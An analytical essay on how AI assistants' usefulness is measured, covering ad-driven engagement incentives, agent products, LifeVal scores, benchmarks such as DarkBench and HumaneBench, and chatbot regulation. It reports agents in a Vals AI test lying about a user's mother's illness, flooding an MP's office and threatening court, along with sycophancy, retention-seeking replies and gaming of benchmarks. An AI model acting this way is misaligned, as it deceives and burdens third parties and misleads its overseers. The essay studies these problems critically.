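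OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February, and ad revenue grew fast. OpenAI put its annualized rate at $100 million in March, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s $1 billion ad run rate*, and at $1 billion on 31 August, in OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). An annualized rate projects recent revenue over twelve months, so a few good weeks can inflate it. The finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the rate was $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) cautions that the $3 billion figure may have been a seasonal peak. The August rate came to less than a dollar a year for each of ChatGPT's more than one billion weekly users, so OpenAI has a lot of room to earn more from each.

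### Hitzig's objection and Anthropic's refusal

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who had spent two years at OpenAI, resigned on the day the test began. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) reported that she explained why in a New York Times essay, "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit". She did not think ads were wrong in themselves. In the essay, which DT Next reprinted, she predicted that the first ads would probably follow OpenAI's principles but later ones might not, because advertising gives the company strong reasons to override its own rules. Facebook had promised its users control of their data and votes on policy, and both promises eroded.

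Hitzig also thought the erosion might have started. She wrote that OpenAI's principles rule out pursuing engagement just to sell more ads, but that the company reportedly optimised for daily active users anyway. Her charge is partly about a problem that predates ads. ChatGPT had none when OpenAI released its sycophantic update in April 2025, so ads can't have caused that update. Her argument is better read as a warning about what happens when each extra visit also brings in money.

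She proposed three alternatives to choosing between ads and high prices:

- Businesses that use AI to do work at scale could pay a surcharge that subsidises free access for everyone else, much as American telecom carriers pay into a fund for rural and low-income households.
- OpenAI could keep the ads but submit to an independent board with binding power over how it uses conversations to target them.
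- A trust or cooperative with a legal duty to users could control their data. Members of MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative, decide case by case whether researchers may see their health records.

The second and third would mainly protect people's data. Only the first would weaken the incentive to seek more visits, because the money to serve free users would no longer depend on how much they used ChatGPT.

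Anthropic had already announced that Claude would stay ad-free. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* gives the example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would explore causes such as stress or habits, while one with ads would also consider whether the conversation is a chance to sell something. Anthropic also objected to ads that appear separately from the answers and don't influence them, arguing that they create an incentive to get people to spend more time and return more often, when the most useful conversation might be a short one.

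Anthropic named return visits as a risk, whereas OpenAI had treated them in 2025 as a sign of usefulness. However, refusing advertising cost Anthropic less than it would have cost OpenAI, because Anthropic earns its money from business contracts and subscriptions and has far fewer free users to pay for. Subscriptions also give a company some reason to want people back, because people tend to cancel the ones they don't use. Anthropic did not rule out changing its policy, and promised only to be open about its reasons if it did.

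### What a promise about minutes leaves out

A columnist for Advisor Perspectives (2026) thought the pledge on time spent would be harder to keep than OpenAI's other promises about ads. Taken literally, it may be one of the easier ones, because the revenue from ads below answers does not depend directly on minutes:

advertising revenue = users × days of use per user × answers per day × ads per answer × revenue per ad

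Here are two invented versions of ChatGPT that show one ad below every answer.

| | Long answers | Short answers |
|---|---|---|
| Questions a person asks per day | 4 | 6 |
| Minutes per question | 2 | 1 |
| Minutes per day | 8 | 6 |
| Ads shown per day | 4 | 6 |

The version with short answers cuts time spent by a quarter and shows 50% more ads. If users ask the two extra questions because the answers left something out, this version is like assistant B from the tax example, and OpenAI could release it without breaking its promise.

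The last term in the formula gives OpenAI an interest in purchases too. In most campaigns, advertisers now either pay by the click or bid for outcomes, such as a sale, according to OpenAI's August announcement. If someone asks ChatGPT about new bicycles and the answer persuades them to repair their old one, an advertiser who wants a sale gets nothing. OpenAI says ads don't influence answers, and nothing it has published contradicts this, but the financial interest exists whether or not anyone acts on it.

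"Optimize" is also vague, since it could refer to a goal for staff, a criterion in A/B tests or a reward in training. A company could keep time spent out of all three and still pick the model that brings people back on more days, as OpenAI did with the version called HH. When the ads went live, OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) again had a passage headed "Long-term value", but it discussed how relevant ads could be and did not repeat the sentence about time. The page also refers readers to the original principles, so the omission is not a retraction.

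### How an outsider could check

*OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that users can't tell whether a company has adjusted answers to favour a product, because they can't see the training data or how the company fine-tuned the model. It recommends regular independent audits and a strict separation between the staff who improve the ads and the staff who shape the model's behaviour.

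To check OpenAI's promise about time, an auditor would need at least four things. One is a record of how OpenAI decided its A/B tests, especially those in which one version raised minutes or visits and another gave better answers. The auditor would also need the reward signals used in training and how much each one counted, the goals OpenAI set for its teams, and a randomly chosen group of free users who see no ads for a year or more. Comparing that group with other users could show the effect of seeing ads, but it would miss any gradual changes that advertising caused in the product, because both groups would get them.

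People who opted out of ads would not be a suitable comparison group. They chose to opt out, and OpenAI gives them fewer free messages a day in exchange, so they may send fewer messages regardless of the ads' effect.

OpenAI has published much less detail. In March, after about six weeks, it reported no effect on "consumer trust metrics" and said that people rarely dismissed ads. In August it said its measures of trust, relevance and overall experience remained strong, but it did not name the measures or give figures. A low dismissal rate is weak evidence, because ignoring an ad takes less effort than dismissing it. Facebook's time-spent goals from 2015 reached a jury only in 2026, and without a lawsuit they might have stayed private.

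### Agents that work while the user is away

Time spent becomes harder to interpret when an assistant can do its work with the app closed. Meta released Muse on 8 September 2026, and *Introducing Muse* (Meta, 2026) describes it as an agent that proactively helps people meet their goals. OpenAI followed three weeks later with Dots, at first for people on a $100-a-month plan and from 2 December for subscribers paying $20. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Dots can browse the web, send emails and buy things, depending on which accounts the user connects.

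OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives examples of what a Dot might do. It might notice that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, check the shop's price-match policy and, once the user approves, start a refund request. It might also watch several websites for apartments that fit the user's budget.

Suppose a woman spends 20 minutes a day for a month looking for an apartment with ChatGPT's help. The next month she leaves the search to an agent and opens the app on only four days, for five minutes each time. Her monthly time falls from 600 minutes to 20, and her active days fall from 30 to 4. By these old measures she has almost stopped using the product, although she now relies on it to find her somewhere to live. Someone who tried the agent and lost interest could leave the same record of visits.

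Visits can also rise for reasons that have little to do with value. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that ChatGPT's Wallet feature completes purchases only with the user's approval. Each request for approval may bring the user back to the app. A company could add needless requests to increase its number of daily users. It could also try to look efficient by removing requests that protect people from expensive mistakes.

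For now, the companies and their analysts mostly report familiar counts. Veiga (2026) reported in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts by 21 October. An account shows that someone was curious enough to try the product, and Meta had encouraged that curiosity with heavy advertising. Sensor Tower estimated that 39% of Meta's advertising spending so far that month went on Muse, according to EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026). The firm also estimated Muse's seven-day retention in the United States at 30%.

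Zuckerberg also said that about 25% of the people who had created a Muse now used it daily, according to Сизов (2026), in *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*, a Ukrainian news report. That figure depends on what counts as use. Internal data described in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* show that a few weeks after the launch, more than 4 million people a week used Muse in some way, but only a little over 3 million gave it a prompt. Roughly a quarter of weekly users therefore gave it no prompt that week, though some may have been reading the results of earlier requests. OpenAI defines an active user as someone who sent a message, which would exclude the whole group.

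The bank BNP Paribas used an even older measure, how often people open the app. People opened Muse less often than ChatGPT or Instagram, and the bank's analyst concluded that it had not yet become a habit, according to 卜 in *Meta Muse爆红后遇留存瓶颈*, a Chinese financial news article. That conclusion was probably right for an app only weeks old. But as people give assistants more standing tasks, opening the app less often will become weaker evidence of failure.

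Counting an agent's running tasks would fix part of the problem, but people forget tasks just as they forget subscriptions. An agent that still checks apartment listings six months after its user has moved would count as heavily used.

Sales may matter more to the companies than any of these counts. Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps complete a sale, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026). If the fee were 2%, Meta would earn $10 if Muse bought someone a $500 television, but nothing if it found that the old one was still under warranty. The $300 refund in OpenAI's example would not count as a sale either, though it would benefit the user.

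A flat subscription gives a company the opposite incentive, to make its agent do less, including less of what the user needs. OpenAI's head of consumer ChatGPT, Adam Fry, has called the work that Dots do "compute-heavy", so every extra task costs the company money while the subscriber pays the same $20.

### Scoring finished tasks

The obvious replacement for counting how much people use an assistant is to count what it helps them get done. OpenAI's *LifeVal* presents a test of how well AI helps people complete everyday tasks. To choose the tasks, OpenAI started from surveys of how people spend their days and asked 3,995 people where they would most want a personal assistant's help. It settled on 169 tasks, such as filling in an application for food assistance.

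*OpenAI, 사람의 일상 과제를 대신 처리하는 능력을 재기 위한 LifeVal 벤치마크* (박정환, 2026), by a Korean developer, explains how LifeVal is scored. A model attempts each task several times and gets a reward between 0 and 1 for each attempt. OpenAI averages the rewards for each task, then averages the results across all 169 tasks. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, scored 49.3%, and GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, scored 80.6%. Most of the gain came by March 2026, and the last step added only 0.6 points.

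If attempts can earn partial credit, a model could score 80% by completing four-fifths of every task, or by finishing four out of five tasks and failing the rest completely. A score of 80.6% therefore does not mean that the model finished 80.6% of the tasks. Finishing four out of five is much more useful to someone applying for food assistance, because an application with a fifth of the answers missing may get them nothing.

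*OpenAI 发布 LifeVal 基准* (杨, 2026) lists some of the example scores, including 93.1% for finding a kindergarten and 90.4% for planning meals for a parent with diabetes. It also notes that outsiders can't reproduce the results because they have neither the full set of tasks nor the scoring code. Over the past year, OpenAI has used LifeVal to steer improvements as well as to track them. AI as Normal Technology's *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* describes the general risk that a task specified precisely enough to serve as a benchmark is also precise enough for developers to optimise for. A model could therefore improve faster on LifeVal's 169 tasks than on the tasks its users bring to it.

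At the highest effort setting, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra scored almost the same, 82.6% and 82.5%, but cost an estimated $9.65 and $20.04 per attempt. These estimates use the prices OpenAI charges developers, and its own costs may be lower, but two attempts with the cheaper model would cost almost as much as a month's $20 subscription. OpenAI has since used LifeVal to compare costs, and told reporters that GPT-6.2 Sol costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on harder everyday tasks. Comparing costs this way is sensible as long as the cheaper model doesn't fail more often on the few tasks where failure is serious.

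Some tasks should end in failure. In *How Far Will AI Assistants Go for a Refund They Can’t Get?* (2026), Vals AI asked six agents to recover £350 for a train ticket after the 28-day deadline for claims had passed. The agents could read the live web, but simulated recipients answered their emails. Over 15 simulated days, Grok 4.7 sent 187 messages, 50 of them to an MP's office. Fable 5.1 told five organisations about the illness of the user's mother and falsely blamed it for the late request. Three agents threatened court proceedings.

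An agent that checked the rules and told the user to give up would have done the most good in this case, but it would score zero on a plain measure of completion, the same as Grok. If pestering works one time in fifty, training on completion would reward it. The measure also leaves out the burden on everyone who has to read the emails. A fairer score would give credit for recognising an impossible task and deduct points for lies, leaked secrets and time taken from other people.

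Outside a test, a company also has to work out what its users were trying to do. This is hard even for people reading the conversation, as the annotators in the study of Bing Copilot found.

### Time saved

For many tasks people mainly want their time back. The calculation looks simple:

time saved = time without the assistant − (time with it + time spent checking and fixing)

Suppose the tax question would have taken 40 minutes with the official guidance. Assistant A takes 2 minutes and saves 38. Assistant B takes 10 minutes spread over two days and saves 30, so it looks nearly as good. But if B's answer also contains an error that takes an hour of letters to the tax office to fix, the saving becomes 40 − 10 − 60 = −30 minutes. A company that counted only the time spent in the conversation would still report 30 minutes saved.

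The first number in the formula has to be estimated because it describes something that never happened. A company can make its product look better by assuming that people work slowly without it, or by counting tasks they would otherwise not have done. Comparing people who have the tool with people who don't is more reliable. For example, the customer-support workers who solved 15% more problems per hour spent about 13% less time on each one (1 − 1 ÷ 1.15).

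Asking people how much time they saved is riskier. Becker, Rush and colleagues at the research organisation METR tested this in a 2025 experiment with 16 experienced programmers, who worked on 246 tasks in software they knew well. The researchers randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards the programmers believed it had made them about 20% faster. They used tools from early 2025, so the slowdown is weak evidence about today's agents. The gap between belief and measurement is still a good reason not to trust estimates from memory.

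With an agent, only the user's own time should count. Nobody loses anything if a Dot spends three hours comparing insurance policies overnight, unless the user then spends two hours checking its work. Saving time also has no value when the purpose of a task is the effort itself. The Turkish students who got their answers from a chatbot probably saved time on their homework, but they did worse in the exam.

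### Questions asked days later

A company could also pick conversations at random, ask the users a week later whether the answer worked, and calculate the share who say it did. By then B's users would know that they had needed a second visit, and some would know whether the tax office had accepted their return. An assistant's pleasant manner also has less influence on responses to a factual question, such as "Did you get the refund?", than on responses to "Were you satisfied?"

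This method is weak because most people won't reply. Suppose 1,000 people receive the question, 200 reply and 160 of those say the answer worked. The company could report a success rate of 80%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 16%, if the answer failed for everyone who didn't reply, to 96%, if it worked for all of them. People who gave up on the assistant are probably among the least likely to reply to its emails.

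The company also chooses when to ask. A week is long enough to notice a missing form but not a mistake that an audit finds two years later. A company that tried several delays could choose the one that gave the best score.

Regret questions are a version of the same idea. The company asks people whether, knowing what they know now, they would still have had the conversation, followed the advice or made the purchase. It can then report the share who would, or count only the minutes that people don't regret, as X said it wanted to. For purchases made by an agent, the company could compare the answers with how many items people return.

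However, people can only regret what they recognise as a mistake. If a chatbot talks someone out of apologising to a friend, they may feel no regret because they now think they were right. Conversely, a frank answer may make someone wish they had never asked about a business plan, even if they are better off for dropping it. A model trained to minimise regret might learn to reassure people about decisions they had already made.

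### Comparison groups that last a year

A company can avoid some of these problems by withholding a feature from a random group of users for a year or more and comparing their averages with those of users who have it. Facebook, for example, would have drawn the wrong conclusion about its clickbait filters if it had ended its test after a month.

An AI company could test a feature such as unprompted messages, memory or ads by giving everyone the same model and withholding the feature from one group. This would be more practical than keeping the group on an old model, because models change so often that the group would soon fall behind for reasons unrelated to what the company wanted to measure. People in the group might still use a rival assistant that has the feature, which would shrink the measured difference between the groups.

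The company still has to choose what a long experiment measures. If it compares only visits, a year-long test shows which version forms the stronger habit. The test is most useful when the company also measures something other than use, such as whether people's tasks succeeded, how they are doing, or whether they can still do the work without help. Serious harm may be too rare to show up even in a large group.

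Companies can misuse these groups by ending a test early when the results look bad, or by publishing only favourable results. Announcing each test's length and main outcome measure in advance would make both harder.

### Testing replies for attempts to keep people talking

Researchers can also test an assistant's behaviour directly, before it affects any user. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 660 prompts that test for six kinds of manipulative behaviour, including user retention. The user-retention prompts give the chatbot an opening to present itself as a friend in ways that are untrue of a machine. Other language models flag the manipulative replies, and the score is the share flagged. The 14 models tested averaged 48% across all six categories. Meta's Llama 3 70B scored 97% on user retention.

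DarkBench measures what the chatbot writes, so it can't show whether a friendly claim makes anyone stay longer. The experiment on chatbots' goodbyes did measure how people responded. Because DarkBench's prompts are public, a developer could also train a model to avoid the flagged phrases and leave subtler ones in place. Most of the prompts test a single reply, so they would miss an attachment that builds over weeks.

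*HumaneBench*, which the group Building Humane Technology released in November 2025, is broader. It tests models on 800 scenarios, such as a teenager asking whether to skip meals to lose weight, and scores the replies from −1 to 1 on principles that include respect for the user's attention. Each model answers with its default settings, with instructions to put people's well-being first, and with instructions to disregard it. Most models improved when told to put well-being first and became harmful when told to disregard it.

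The third condition is realistic because companies can write such instructions, as xAI did for Grok's companion characters. A good score with default settings is therefore weak evidence of how a chatbot will behave in an app that adds its own instructions. Scores also depend on the judges' idea of humane behaviour. A judge that marks down long conversations might penalise a chatbot for staying with someone who needs to talk, and a developer who trained a model to score well with that judge could end up with a curt assistant that sends people away too soon.

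### What the law requires

Lawmakers have mostly regulated particular harms and left companies free to choose their metrics. California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship across conversations, but not those used only for purposes such as customer service. Operators must make clear that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could be misled. They must also have a procedure for responding to users who express thoughts of suicide, and from July 2027 they must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services.

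If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours during a continuing conversation to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. A teenager who talks to a companion for half an hour six times a day could spend three hours with it and never see the reminder. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

An early version of the bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use. The requirement would have covered the slot-machine effect that Tristan Harris described in feeds, and perhaps chatbots' clingy replies when users say goodbye. Legislators removed it before the bill passed, so the law does not prohibit a company from training a companion chatbot to prolong conversations.

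In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain, among other things, how they make money from user engagement and how they test companion chatbots for harm to children. The companies must answer, but the commission has not set rules for engagement, and the inquiry does not require them to change their products. If the commission publishes what it learns, the public could get some of the evidence that OpenAI's pledge lacks.

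In the European Union, Article 5 of the AI Act has since February 2025 banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A companion chatbot that begs a lonely user not to leave might qualify if a regulator could demonstrate such harm, but a few wasted minutes would not be enough. A separate provision covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. The Digital Services Act also bans deceptive interface design on online platforms, a category that fits social networks better than chatbots.

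In December 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules for humanlike chatbots that would bar providers from making it a design goal to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. Providers would also have to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use, and emotional companion chatbots could not obstruct users who wanted to leave. The rule on leaving would be fairly easy to enforce, because an inspector could say goodbye to a chatbot and read the reply. The rule on design goals would be harder to enforce because it would require internal evidence, and a company that had kept whichever version brought users back might have no document naming dependence as a goal.
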